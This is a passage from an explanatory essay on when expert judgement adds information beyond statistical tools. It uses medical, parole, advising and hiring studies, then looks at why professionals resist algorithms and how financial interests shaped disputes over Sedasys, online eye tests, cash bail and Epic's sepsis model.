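If the expert has no useful private information, swapping the judgements within a pair shouldn't matter. The hypothesis under test is Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, meaning that the outcome Y is independent of the expert's judgement Ŷ once we know the recorded facts X. If the shuffled judgements almost never do as well as the real ones, the hypothesis is probably false.

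Suppose Harris and another prisoner, Dunn, have identical answers. The board predicts that Harris will stay out of trouble and Dunn won't, and it is right about both. Swapping the two forecasts would make both wrong. Now suppose there are 50 pairs with identical answers. In 40 of them, swapping the forecasts doesn't change how many are right, because the board made the same forecast for both men or both men had the same outcome. In the other ten, the board was right about both men nine times and wrong about both once. Coin tosses would do at least that well only about 1% of the time (11 in 1,024), so the board probably knows something that isn't in the five answers.

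A board could pass this test and still forecast worse than the table. It might notice who has stopped drinking but give too little weight to previous convictions, so comparing hit rates would not reveal what it knows. The test is also more specific than C in the lens model equation, because skill at combining the facts in a file can't help anyone tell apart two men whose files are identical.

### What emergency doctors knew

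Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors must decide whether to admit these patients. The Glasgow-Blatchford score helps by combining nine facts, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting, into a total from 0 to 23. Guidelines advise that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

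The researchers treated each admission as a forecast that the patient would have a bad outcome. A bad outcome meant needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or returning to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had a bad outcome. The table compares the doctors' decisions with four simple rules based on the score.

| Who is admitted | Share of all patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
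|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Three of the four rules made more correct decisions than the doctors. The most accurate one would be a bad way to decide admissions, because it sends home 27% of the patients who go on to have a bad outcome. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 is a fairer comparison, because it admits fewer patients than the doctors did and misses only about one more in every 100 bad outcomes.

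The doctors nevertheless passed the test easily. Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in two, and none of 1,000 shuffled sets of decisions had as few errors as the real set. The doctors may, for example, have asked about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't included in the score and may not be in a patient's records.

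This is strong evidence that the doctors had useful private information, but weaker evidence of how much they had, because a swap made no difference in 956 of the 1,000 pairs. Doctors who admit 86% of their patients rarely make different decisions about two similar patients, so few pairs provide evidence of what they know.

### Who should have the final say?

A hospital could add the doctors' judgement to the formula, as Wittman did with the psychiatrist's verdict on a patient's character, so the doctors' success doesn't mean that they should be free to overrule the score.

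Suppose 100 prisoners have three points each, and 40 of them will reoffend. The board marks 50 as dangerous, of whom 25 reoffend, and 50 as safe, of whom 15 do. It is right about 60 of the 100, no better than predicting that none will reoffend. But the clerk can now give the first group a risk of 50% and the second a risk of 30%, instead of 40% for everyone, which improves the Brier score from .24 to .23. The table still determines the decision, but because the board marked Harris as safe, his risk falls below the 35% limit and he goes free.

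Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, prove a general version of this. Identical cases are scarce when files contain many facts, so they form groups of cases that no model in some chosen family can usefully tell apart. Within each group they use regression to predict the outcome from the expert's judgement. If both are on a scale from 0 to 1, the average squared error in the group is lower than that of any model in the family by at least

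4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)²

less a small allowance for imperfect grouping. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the outcome and the judgement rise and fall together. It is .05 among the 100 prisoners, and 4 × .05² is .01, exactly the improvement in the Brier score. If the covariance is zero, the regression gives the expert no weight.

The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the bleeding patients and sorted them into seven groups that simple decision trees could not usefully divide further. The doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes within the groups. But adding those decisions to the forecasts for 724 patients set aside for testing reduced the average squared error only from .144 to .136, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

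They also looked at policies that leave some groups to the doctors and automate the rest. One policy left a single group to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. Among patients without a bad outcome, it cut the share admitted needlessly from 77.0% to 53.6%. However, it admitted only 97.4% of patients who did have a bad outcome, compared with 99.7% for the doctors and a guideline minimum of 99%. The researchers picked out this policy using results from the same 724 patients, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

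Experts can also add something without private information. Alur, Raghavan and Shah compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at spotting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays, and found no clear difference overall. But in 148 cases, all eight algorithms reported a collapse. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had one and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42, but missed 17 of the 106. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they must have read the images differently from the algorithms.

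That radiologist was right about 107 of the 148 patients, and the algorithms were right about 106. Letting the radiologist overrule them would therefore add about one miss for every false alarm it removed, a trade few patients would welcome. The "correct" diagnosis was also the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so the three radiologists may have scored well partly because they had the same training as those five.

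### When decisions hide the outcomes

All these methods need data on outcomes, but an expert's decisions often determine which outcomes anybody sees. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can make experts look worse or better than they are.

Suppose 100 prisoners have three points each, and 40 of them would reoffend if released. The board has private information about 20 of them and keeps those 20 in prison. Sixteen of the 20 would have reoffended. Of the 80 it releases, 24 (30%) reoffend. A researcher who has only the records of released men will conclude that men with three points carry a 30% risk, and that all of them could be released under the 35% rule. If all 100 were released, 40% would reoffend. The board's good judgement has made the table look safer than it is. The swapping test wouldn't reveal this either, because the board made the same forecast for every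 man it released.

Now suppose the board picked the 20 because of prejudice and only eight of them would have reoffended, the same rate as among the rest. The other 12 never get the chance to prove the board wrong. If the board counts every refusal as a crime prevented, its record will contain no false alarms.

To correct for this, researchers need outcomes for some of the people whom the experts would have refused. A state could release a few prisoners at random, but few politicians would defend that. Researchers can also compare strict and lenient boards that receive similar prisoners, because the lenient boards release some whom the strict boards would have kept.

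The problem is milder for the bleeding patients. The hospitals knew whether the patients they sent home came back, and a specialist rather than the emergency doctor usually decided who needed a procedure. Alur and colleagues think this removes much of the difficulty, but some remains. An admitted patient might have a procedure he would have managed without at home, which makes the admission look correct. Another patient, who would have died at home, might recover on the ward after drugs and a transfusion and be counted as a needless admission.

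### Advisers who change the outcome

Experts whose job is to prevent the outcome they foresee are even harder to judge. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers in a randomised trial that began at Georgia State University in 2016. Software flagged students at risk of failing, and specially trained advisers reviewed their plans and met them regularly. These students' six-year graduation rate was 7% higher than that of students with ordinary advisers. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 actions they took, such as telling a student to change courses.

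Schechtman and colleagues ran the swapping test on these actions instead of on forecasts. They paired students whose records at enrolment were similar, swapped the advisers' actions, and checked whether the real actions tracked grades, or staying enrolled, better than the swapped ones. Five of the 20 types of action passed. These accounted for 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the data, so the researchers estimate that advisers may have used their expertise to target about two-thirds of their actions. This estimate is generous because it counts every action of a type that passed.

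Three of the five actions were associated with lower grades: correcting a student's schedule, warning about progress towards a degree, and asking the student to make an appointment. The advice may have done harm, but it is more likely that advisers were contacting students who were already in trouble, one of whom had no permanent place to live. Such a student could benefit from the help and still get worse grades than a matched student who never needed any.

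Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of actions and outcomes are not enough to determine whether an adviser knows something the algorithm does not. They say an adviser shows expertise when an action helps the student, the adviser chose it because of a circumstance missing from the algorithm's data, and that circumstance made the action more helpful. Advice that meets this definition can leave the same records as advice that doesn't. Under a standard assumption, expert advice produces a link between actions and outcomes that the recorded facts can't explain, but other things can produce that link too.

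The researchers therefore read the advisers' notes. One adviser had arranged classes close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult, which is a good example of useful private information. But of the 166 reasons advisers gave for asking students to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, typically a missed appointment or a failure to book one, which a booking system could detect. Students whose advisers recommended a schedule were more likely to stay enrolled, but students who ask about next term's classes probably intend to come back anyway.

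A bigger weakness is that the researchers matched students only on facts from enrolment and had no access to the software's risk scores. Two matched students might have had very different grades the previous term. An adviser who reacted to those grades could pass the test, even though the university's computers held the same information.

The trial's success doesn't show what the advisers' judgement contributed either. Each adviser had about 150 students, while the university's usual ratio was 300 to one, so the students may have benefited from more attention. None of the other ten institutions in the trial had significant gains, and several struggled to keep enough advisers. To isolate the value of judgement, a university could give all its advisers the same software and the same number of students, and decide at random which advisers may depart from a fixed response to the software's alerts.

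## Why do experts keep preferring their own judgement?

An expert who knows something that isn't in the data has a good reason to rely on it. But experts in many fields kept preferring their own judgement after studies showed that whatever they knew didn't help them beat a simple tally. Mellers, Lu and McCoy review the dispute from its classic period onwards in *Predicting the future with humans and AI*, and still find widespread resistance to algorithms. Critics often attribute this resistance to self-interest. They may be right, but most of them infer the motive from the resistance itself, which can have other causes.

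### The accusation

Meehl suggested in 1986 that professionals resist formulas partly because they fear "technological unemployment". In 1996 he and Grove listed six reasons for the resistance. Five were fear of losing work, threats to self-image, attachment to a theory, the belief that formulas dehumanise clients, and a general dislike of seeing computers beat people at anything. For example, it sometimes bothered people who weren't chess masters when chess programs began to defeat grandmasters. The sixth reason, which they thought was probably the biggest, was poor education. They said many psychologists had no idea that anyone had compared formulas with expert judgement, and no more than about two dozen American psychology departments strongly taught their clinical students to insist on scientific proof. Grove and Meehl thought poor education could explain why most practitioners were wrong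 even if none of them had a motive to be.

The best-known critics of the professions blamed ignorance more than self-interest, but they offered no data for either explanation. The social workers and law partners they describe are invented examples. Their figure for psychology departments is only an impression, though they knew the field well.

They did notice a pattern in how their opponents argued, which Dawes called the "vacuum argument". An objector says that some clinicians are better than others. When told that even the best don't beat the equation, he says that clinicians need feedback. When told that feedback makes little difference, he says it must have been the wrong kind. At each step he relies on a study that nobody has done. Someone protecting an income might well argue like this, but so might someone sincerely sure of being right, and scientists often defend a favourite theory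 in the same way.

In *House of Cards* (1994), his book about American psychotherapy, Dawes argued more broadly that therapists' training and experience did little to make them more effective, and that the profession still claimed special authority because of them. The book gives considerable evidence that psychologists claimed more than their own research supported. Psychologists also profited from those claims, but Dawes could not show that they would have stopped making them without the profits.

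The wine trade had a similar quarrel around 1990, when Orley Ashenfelter, a Princeton economist, showed that the weather could predict the price of mature red Bordeaux. The best vintages followed a wet winter, a warm growing season and dry weather before the harvest. The weather and the wine's age explained about 80% of the differences in price between vintages, and anyone could look them up before the wine was ready to drink. Many in the trade were furious. Robert Parker, the most influential critic, called it a Neanderthal way of looking at wine. Both men had an interest in the outcome, since Parker made his living by tasting and Ashenfelter sold a newsletter. But Parker might have been just as dismissive if the equation had threatened nobody's income, because people who love wine tend to think you have to taste it to judge it.

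The most serious reply to Meehl came from Robert Holt, a clinical psychologist who argued with him for some 40 years. In 1958 Holt objected that many of the comparisons were unfair. Building a formula requires finding out which facts predict the outcome, while the clinicians often had to guess from whatever was in the file. Holt called this "naive" clinical prediction. He thought a fair test would use "sophisticated" clinicians, who first study what they are predicting and which measurements help, and then combine the results by judgement. He also pointed out that people use judgement to decide what to predict and what to measure, long before they combine any results.

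Dawes would have agreed with the last point. But later evidence went against Holt on the final step, and by 1986 he had conceded it. He wrote that clinicians who still believed they could predict anything better than a suitably programmed computer were foolish and at times unethical. Holt had as much to lose as other clinicians, but his argument doesn't look self-interested, because he made a specific objection that research could test and gave up the part that failed.

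### Do experts fear being replaced?

Nolan, Carter and Dalal (2016), in *Threat of Technological Unemployment*, tested Meehl's conjecture in hiring. The "technology" in the title was only a structured interview, in which a manager asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on set scales. According to NeoAcademic's *Hiring Managers Fear Being Replaced by Technology* (2016), 468 online workers in the first study read about a manager who had just hired someone, and rated how far the decision was the manager's own doing. They gave the manager less credit when the manager had used a structured interview, and also when the manager had combined the information mechanically. Differences between the versions they read explained 27% of the variation in their ratings, which is a lot for a study of this kind.

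The second study asked 150 people with hiring experience how they would feel about using these methods themselves. They expected to lose credit too. Those who expected to lose more credit were more worried about their value to their employer and less willing to use the methods.

Nolan, Dalal and Carter (2020), in *Threat of Technological Unemployment, Use Intentions, and the Promotion of Structured Interviews*, repeated the test with 360 people who had hired staff. Each imagined hiring an assistant and read descriptions of a structured interview and an ordinary one, in which they would choose their own questions and use their own judgement. The table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

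| Statement | Ordinary interview | Structured interview |
|---|---|---|
| Others would see the decision as mine | 4.17 | 2.85 |
| Using this would make me seem less valuable to my employer | 2.21 | 2.80 |
| I would use this | 3.28 | 2.98 |

Nolan and colleagues then estimated that worries about losing credit, and feeling less valuable as a result, lowered people's willingness to use the structured interview by 0.60 points. With both worries held constant, people were 0.33 points more willing to use it than the ordinary interview. On this reading, managers thought the structured interview was the better method but avoided it because of how it would make them look.

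This is the most direct evidence for Meehl's conjecture, but it is not very strong. An average of 2.80 is below the middle of the scale, so the typical respondent didn't agree that the structured interview was a threat. Everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, about a hypothetical job, and a manager who dislikes structured interviews might say they would make him look bad for that reason alone. The statement about value doesn't mention losing a job either, so if respondents feared anything, it was losing credit.

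Some of the 360 also read about the evidence for structured interviews. According to one message, scores from structured interviews typically explain 32% of the variation in later job performance, and scores from ordinary interviews 4%. Nolan expected this message to make the structured interview more threatening, because it shows managers how little their judgement is worth. It had no clear effect of that kind, but people who read it became more worried about using the ordinary interview.

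Among people who read nothing about the evidence, 36% preferred the structured interview, compared with 60% of those who read that ordinary interviews would lose them 28 percentage points of predictive power. This is the biggest gap between any two of the seven groups, which had about 50 people each, so luck may have enlarged it. Still, it fits Grove and Meehl's guess that much of the resistance comes from ignorance, because a few sentences of information would not remove a manager's interest in looking valuable.

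### People with no profession to protect

If resistance to algorithms comes from professional interest, people with no profession at stake shouldn't resist them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people, most of them students or online workers.

In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of a business school admissions officer. They saw real applicants' test scores, essay ratings, work experience and other details, and had to predict how each applicant had ranked among their classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. One group first saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and their actual results. Another group made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results. A third group did both, and a fourth went straight to the next stage.

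Everyone then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five points of the truth. People would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. In the business school task, the model's forecasts correlated .53 with students' results, while people's own forecasts correlated .16.

People who had seen the model forecast were much less likely to choose it, but seeing their own mistakes didn't put them off their own forecasts in the same way. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it forecast, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

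The same thing happened when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. In the larger of two studies using this task, with 1,036 people, the model was off by an average of 4.3 places and the participants by 8.3. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance "algorithm aversion", meaning that people rely on an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants.

One reason seems to be that people expect too much of algorithms. In the airline study, participants who went straight to the choice guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. Many participants also believed, as professionals say in their own defence, that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In the admissions task, they also thought people were better at spotting exceptions, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

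None of the participants in these experiments had a profession to protect, and they had a financial interest in choosing the model. A parole board with no self-interest might therefore also lose faith in a table after watching it fail a few times, so the board's resistance is weak evidence about its motives. The experiments don't rule out self-interest, since professionals could be both disappointed by an algorithm and afraid of it. Disappointment also can't explain why someone rejects a formula they have never seen make a mistake.

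Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that lay people often prefer advice from an algorithm. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then change their answer. They generally moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This conflicts less with Dietvorst's results than it appears to, because these participants hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst's first study, people who had seen no forecasts also had more confidence in the model than in themselves.

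One of Logg's experiments compared 301 lay people with 70 national security professionals who regularly made forecasts. The professionals gave less weight to the algorithm's advice, and their accuracy suffered. They had careers at stake, but a fear of being replaced by algorithms should have made them especially wary of algorithms, and they discounted advice from people as well. They seem to have thought that they didn't need help from anyone. They might also have wanted to look authoritative, which would be another kind of self-interest. The experiment can't settle which it was, because it included only 70 professionals, all from one field.

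### Overconfidence, control and blame

Overconfidence would explain the professionals' behaviour even if they weren't protecting their jobs or income. Dietvorst's second study provides some support for this. Some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 points of the truth, while others had to meet a stricter standard. Those with the easier target were more confident in their own forecasts and less willing to use the model, though they trusted the model about as much as the others did. Dietvorst and colleagues also cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a forecasting rule and did worse as a result.

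Experts who rarely learn how their cases turned out, such as parole board members, get little feedback that could correct their confidence in their own judgement. But poor feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst's participants saw the right answer after every forecast, often saw the model beat them, and in many cases still chose their own forecasts over the model's.

Professionals may also resent being managed. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes fieldwork by Sarah Brayne among Los Angeles police officers and by Angèle Christin among prosecutors and judges. Both groups felt that managers could use predictive software to monitor them and limit their discretion. Some stalled, and some manipulated the data to make the software useless. If this explains the resistance, the critics are right that self-interest drives it, but the interest is control over one's work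 rather than the one they name.

Pruss looked for similar fears in Pennsylvania, where criminal courts introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2020. She interviewed 23 people, 15 of them judges. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision. Some of the judges' remarks sound like self-protection. One said that if a computer program was going to do everything, "then you don't need me out there". Seven judges thought their own sentencing was better than other judges', which sounds more like overconfidence. Nine said that judges don't like anyone telling them what to do, but didn't think this applied to themselves.

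Pruss nevertheless concludes that fear of losing skill or control doesn't adequately explain why judges ignored the tool. A small majority of them supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process, and most followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which limit their discretion far more than an advisory tool does.

Her explanation is that the tool wasn't much use. It added up points for age, previous convictions and other facts, but after years of public criticism the state's sentencing commission had decided not to show judges the score. If a defendant's risk was low or high, the judge saw only the words "Additional Information", a suggestion to consider ordering a background report. Judges already had their own habits about ordering these reports, and nearly half didn't find them helpful. Several judges didn't know where on the form to look for the tool's recommendation.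 One didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

Judges who feared for their authority might prefer to tell a researcher that the tool was useless, and only 17% of those Pruss approached agreed to talk to her. She is also open about her involvement in campaigns against this kind of technology, which her finding helps. But the commission's own figures support her main point, showing no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports. Even a judge with no interest to protect could easily ignore a tool that gives the same message about the safest defendants and the most dangerous ones.

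Sometimes the obstacles are practical. *First impressions matter*, a study of fingerprint analysis, points out that examiners, whatever their views on statistics, may lack a statistical tool because of problems with business models, software support or training.

In 1980 J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, proposed the "seer-sucker theory", which holds that however much evidence there is that seers don't exist, suckers will pay for them. One reason he suggested was that clients want to avoid responsibility. A company that hires the best-known forecaster can blame him if the forecast fails, even if a cheap formula would have done as well. Armstrong's account of clients' motives is conjecture, like Meehl's account of experts' motives. But if Armstrong is right, experts could keep their work without having to defend it, and could sincerely take the steady demand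 as proof that their judgement is good.

### The same evidence with a different stake

To measure how much of the resistance comes from self-interest, researchers would have to vary only what people stand to lose. Suppose a state shows all its parole board members the same record of the table's forecasts and their own. It guarantees half the members, chosen at random, their posts and fees for ten years, whatever it decides about the table. The other half will lose their posts if the state adopts the table. Each member then says privately which method forecasts better.

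Overconfidence, poor training and disappointment with the table's mistakes should affect both halves about equally. If the members with insecure posts think less of the table, the difference must come from what they stand to lose. If the two halves agree, fear of losing income probably isn't distorting their beliefs. Pride still could be, because even people with guaranteed salaries can be embarrassed when a table outperforms them. The debating competitions described earlier came close to this design, since organisers assigned the sides at random, but the debaters' careers didn't depend on the result.

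Dietvorst's fourth study allows a similar rough comparison. It paired each of 354 new participants with someone from the first study and showed them exactly what that person had seen. The new participants then chose between the model's forecasts and the other person's, so their own weren't at stake. They were more likely to choose the model than people in the first study had been. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may be more averse to an algorithm when it threatens to replace their own forecasts, but they are cautious because they ran the two studies separately and with different people. Participants in the first study had only their pride in some guesses about business students to protect. Professionals also have fees to lose, and when those fees change, researchers can sometimes see whether opinions change too.

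## How does money shape the case for and against algorithms?

Anaesthetists, optometrists and bail agents in the United States have all campaigned against systems that threatened their income, saying they were protecting the public. Firms that sell or use algorithms make similar claims. It is usually easy to find out who stood to gain from a dispute, and sometimes there is enough evidence to check who was right.

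### The sedation machine

Colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel, is uncomfortable enough that many American patients want sedation. An anaesthetist's fee could add up to $2,000 to the bill, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015). Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine provided the sedation for $150 to $200.

Sedasys gave patients propofol, a sedative that wears off within minutes. A doctor or nurse chose a dose rate, and the machine monitored the patient's breathing, pulse and blood oxygen. From time to time a computerised voice told the patient to squeeze a handset. If the patient stopped breathing or ran short of oxygen, the machine cut off the drug.

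Propofol's label reserved it for people trained in general anaesthesia. Gastroenterologists, who perform colonoscopies, had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to remove this restriction. The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed them, and its *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol* (2010) records that the FDA kept the restriction. The gastroenterologists and their hospitals had an interest too, because patients who wake sooner make room for others. An administrator in Toledo, Ohio, hoped that Sedasys would add two or three procedures a day to the 15 that each of his colonoscopy suites handled.

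Anaesthetists lobbied against Sedasys for years, arguing that no machine could match their skill or handle an emergency. Their society also complained of a lack of safety data, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's ASC Review.

Johnson & Johnson did have a trial, which in 2007 randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight centres to Sedasys or to the usual method, in which a nurse gives midazolam, a slower sedative, with an opioid. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) reports that among colonoscopy patients, 5% of those on Sedasys ran low on oxygen, compared with 15% of the others. The Sedasys group also recovered in an average of 2.7 minutes instead of 6.3. However, excessive sedation was one of the dangers the anaesthetists had warned about, and 12 of the 496 Sedasys patients became more deeply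 sedated than intended, compared with 5 of the 504 others. That difference could be due to chance, and no Sedasys patient died or went into hospital.

No anaesthetist sedated anyone in the trial, so it couldn't show whether the machine was as safe as an anaesthetist. The two groups also received different drugs, so the quick recovery may have been due more to propofol than to the machine.

In 2009 an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approving Sedasys with conditions, but the agency rejected it the following year. The FDA approved the machine in 2013, but only for fairly healthy adults and only where an anaesthesia professional was on site. By then the anaesthetists' society, expecting approval, had switched to lobbying for restrictive guidelines. Johnson & Johnson's press release, *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013), claimed that the machine "reduces risks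 associated with oversedation". This is defensible if it refers to loss of oxygen, but few readers would guess that the FDA had listed deeper-than-intended sedation as the machine's main risk.

Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in March 2016, when only four hospitals had tried it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016), it was unclear how much the anaesthetists' hostility had hurt sales. Gapinski (2016) reports a financial explanation from Carl Noback, who worked for a firm that supplies anaesthesia services. Insurers typically paid the gastroenterologist and the hospital one sum for the procedure, equipment and drugs, and paid an anaesthetist separately. A hospital that used Sedasys had to buy the machine's disposable parts out of its own share, while the insurer saved the anaesthetist's fee. Hospitals therefore had a financial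 reason to avoid the cheaper method, whatever they thought of its safety.

Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the design of Sedasys. It could lower the dose automatically but not raise it, it was too slow for busy clinics, and it could provide only moderate sedation. Both are anaesthetists, which is a reason to be wary of their account, but they also credit Sedasys with fewer adverse events and more satisfied patients than the usual method. One Seattle hospital had used it in more than 8,000 procedures and was sorry to lose it.

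### Eye tests at home

Many optometrists sell glasses to the people whose eyes they test. Opternative, a Chicago company now called Visibly, began offering a $40 online eye test, according to BioSpace's *An Online Vision-Test Startup Is Suing For The Right To Operate*. The customer stands ten feet from a computer screen and answers questions aloud, and a licensed eye doctor reviews the recording. The test is only for people aged 18 to 55 who have had a prescription before.

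South Carolina's optometrists backed a 2016 law that in effect banned online eye exams for glasses. The governor, Nikki Haley, vetoed it because she thought it stifled competition "for the benefit of a single industry", according to MobiHealthNews' *Judge dismisses Opternative's suit against South Carolina eye care law*. Legislators overrode her, and Opternative, which provided the exams, sued. The state Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company after almost ten years of litigation, Holdman (2026) reported in *SC Supreme Court upholds ban of online eye exams for glasses*.

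The company's lawyers said optometrists wanted people in their offices so they could sell them glasses. The optometrists replied that an in-person exam can catch glaucoma, diabetes and other diseases before the patient notices anything. The American Optometric Association's *AOA Statement on Opternative and Institute of Justice Lawsuit Against South Carolina* also called online services "ineffective and unproven".

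Measuring eyesight and detecting disease are separate tasks. The FDA has cleared the test, which is some evidence that it measures eyesight properly. But even a perfect eyesight test would not find glaucoma, and the company's own lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2022) accept that it doesn't replace a full examination. The optometrists' better argument is therefore that the test can't detect disease. Oddly, that argument applies equally to people who don't need glasses, since they can get glaucoma too, yet the law doesn't require them to have an examination.

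Eye doctors already use the technology in 35 states, so researchers could compare whether doctors diagnose these diseases later in states with a ban than in states without one. The court didn't need this comparison because it was deciding only whether the state's constitution allowed the law. It relied on the testimony of two specialists.

South Carolina's ophthalmologists, medical doctors who also perform eye surgery, know at least as much about eye disease as optometrists do, but presumably depend less on selling glasses. Kurt Heitman told Holdman that the state ophthalmologists' organisation did not share the optometrists' concern, and that young, healthy people with glasses don't need an examination every year. He wondered how anyone could oppose an accurate test except to protect revenue.

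This suggests that income affected the optometrists' view, but the evidence is weak. Heitman is only one doctor, and one of the two specialists who testified in favour of office examinations was a neuro-ophthalmologist. Ophthalmologists also compete with optometrists for patients, so they have their own reasons to doubt the optometrists' arguments.

### Who sits on the licensing board?

Optometrists in South Carolina had to persuade legislators, but in other disputes a profession can act through the state board that licenses it, whose members often practise the profession themselves. The US Supreme Court considered such a board in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a case about teeth whitening. The ruling would apply equally to a board of optometrists that tried to stop an online eye test.

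Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. When non-dentists began whitening teeth at lower prices, dentists complained to the board, more often about the prices than about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the non-dentists and their suppliers to stop. The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of breaking competition law, and the board replied that state agencies were exempt.

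The court ruled against the board by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises what it does. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, warned that professional standards can blend with a wish to limit competition, and that practitioners themselves may find it hard to tell the two apart. He didn't accuse the dentists of bad faith. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that the board was a state agency whoever sat on it, and that states had put practitioners on such boards for more than a century.

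The majority's rule, like the National Academies' approach to conflicts of interest, depends on circumstances, so nobody has to prove what a dentist was thinking. But the rule doesn't apply to legislatures, which is a large gap. It could not have helped Visibly, because South Carolina's ban was a law.

### Cash bail in California

A bail bond company guarantees a defendant's bail for a fee. In 2018 California passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessments that would advise judges on whom to release before trial. The bail industry, which stood to lose all its business in the state, collected enough signatures to force a referendum (KQED, *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California*, 2020).

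A "yes" vote on Proposition 25 would have kept the new law. According to the California Secretary of State (2020), by 14 October its supporters had raised $13.4 million and its opponents $10.2 million, of which $9.8 million went to a committee sponsored by the American Bail Association. The supporters still lost, by 55.4% to 44.6% in the count Courthouse News reported the day after the election.

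In the official voter guide, published by the California Secretary of State, supporters of Proposition 25 fairly described bail as a $2 billion industry that was spending millions to protect itself. But LAist's *Prop 25 Fails* noted that the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California and the state's NAACP, a civil rights organisation, were on the same side as the bail agents. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) that the risk tools encode biases of race and class. None of these groups earns anything from bail, so the industry's motives are no reason to dismiss the objection when they make it.

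The bail industry could still profit from their objections. Governor Gavin Newsom complained that the industry had "weaponized" the disagreement among reformers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 25, which would have abolished California's cash bail system, is rejected* (2020). If he was right, the bail agents acted similarly to the drug companies Holman and Bruner describe, which funded researchers whose views already suited them.

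The "yes" side also had an interested donor, the financier John Arnold, who gave $5 million. His foundation had developed a risk assessment that many American courts use. The foundation gives the tool away, so he stood to gain in reputation rather than sales.

The opponents' committee called the measure "unfair, unsafe and costly". Only the charge that it was unsafe concerns how well the tools forecast. Researchers could have checked that charge against court records, because courts in parts of California already used such tools. The referendum couldn't settle whether the measure was unsafe, and neither did a 2021 ruling by the state's supreme court, which barred judges from keeping people in jail only because they cannot afford bail but left cash bail in place.

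### A vendor's figures for its own product

Epic Systems makes the electronic records software that many American hospitals use. It also sells them a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic therefore had an interest in reporting high accuracy, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside the company had published a serious evaluation of it.

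In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model scored 63%, while Epic's fact sheet gave 76% to 83%, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The score is how often the model rates a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than one without, and guessing would score 50%. Some coverage, including MedCity News (2021), mistook the 63% for the share of patients the model classified correctly.

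At the alert level the researchers tested, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one alarm in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases, so its alarms would only occasionally have given doctors useful information.

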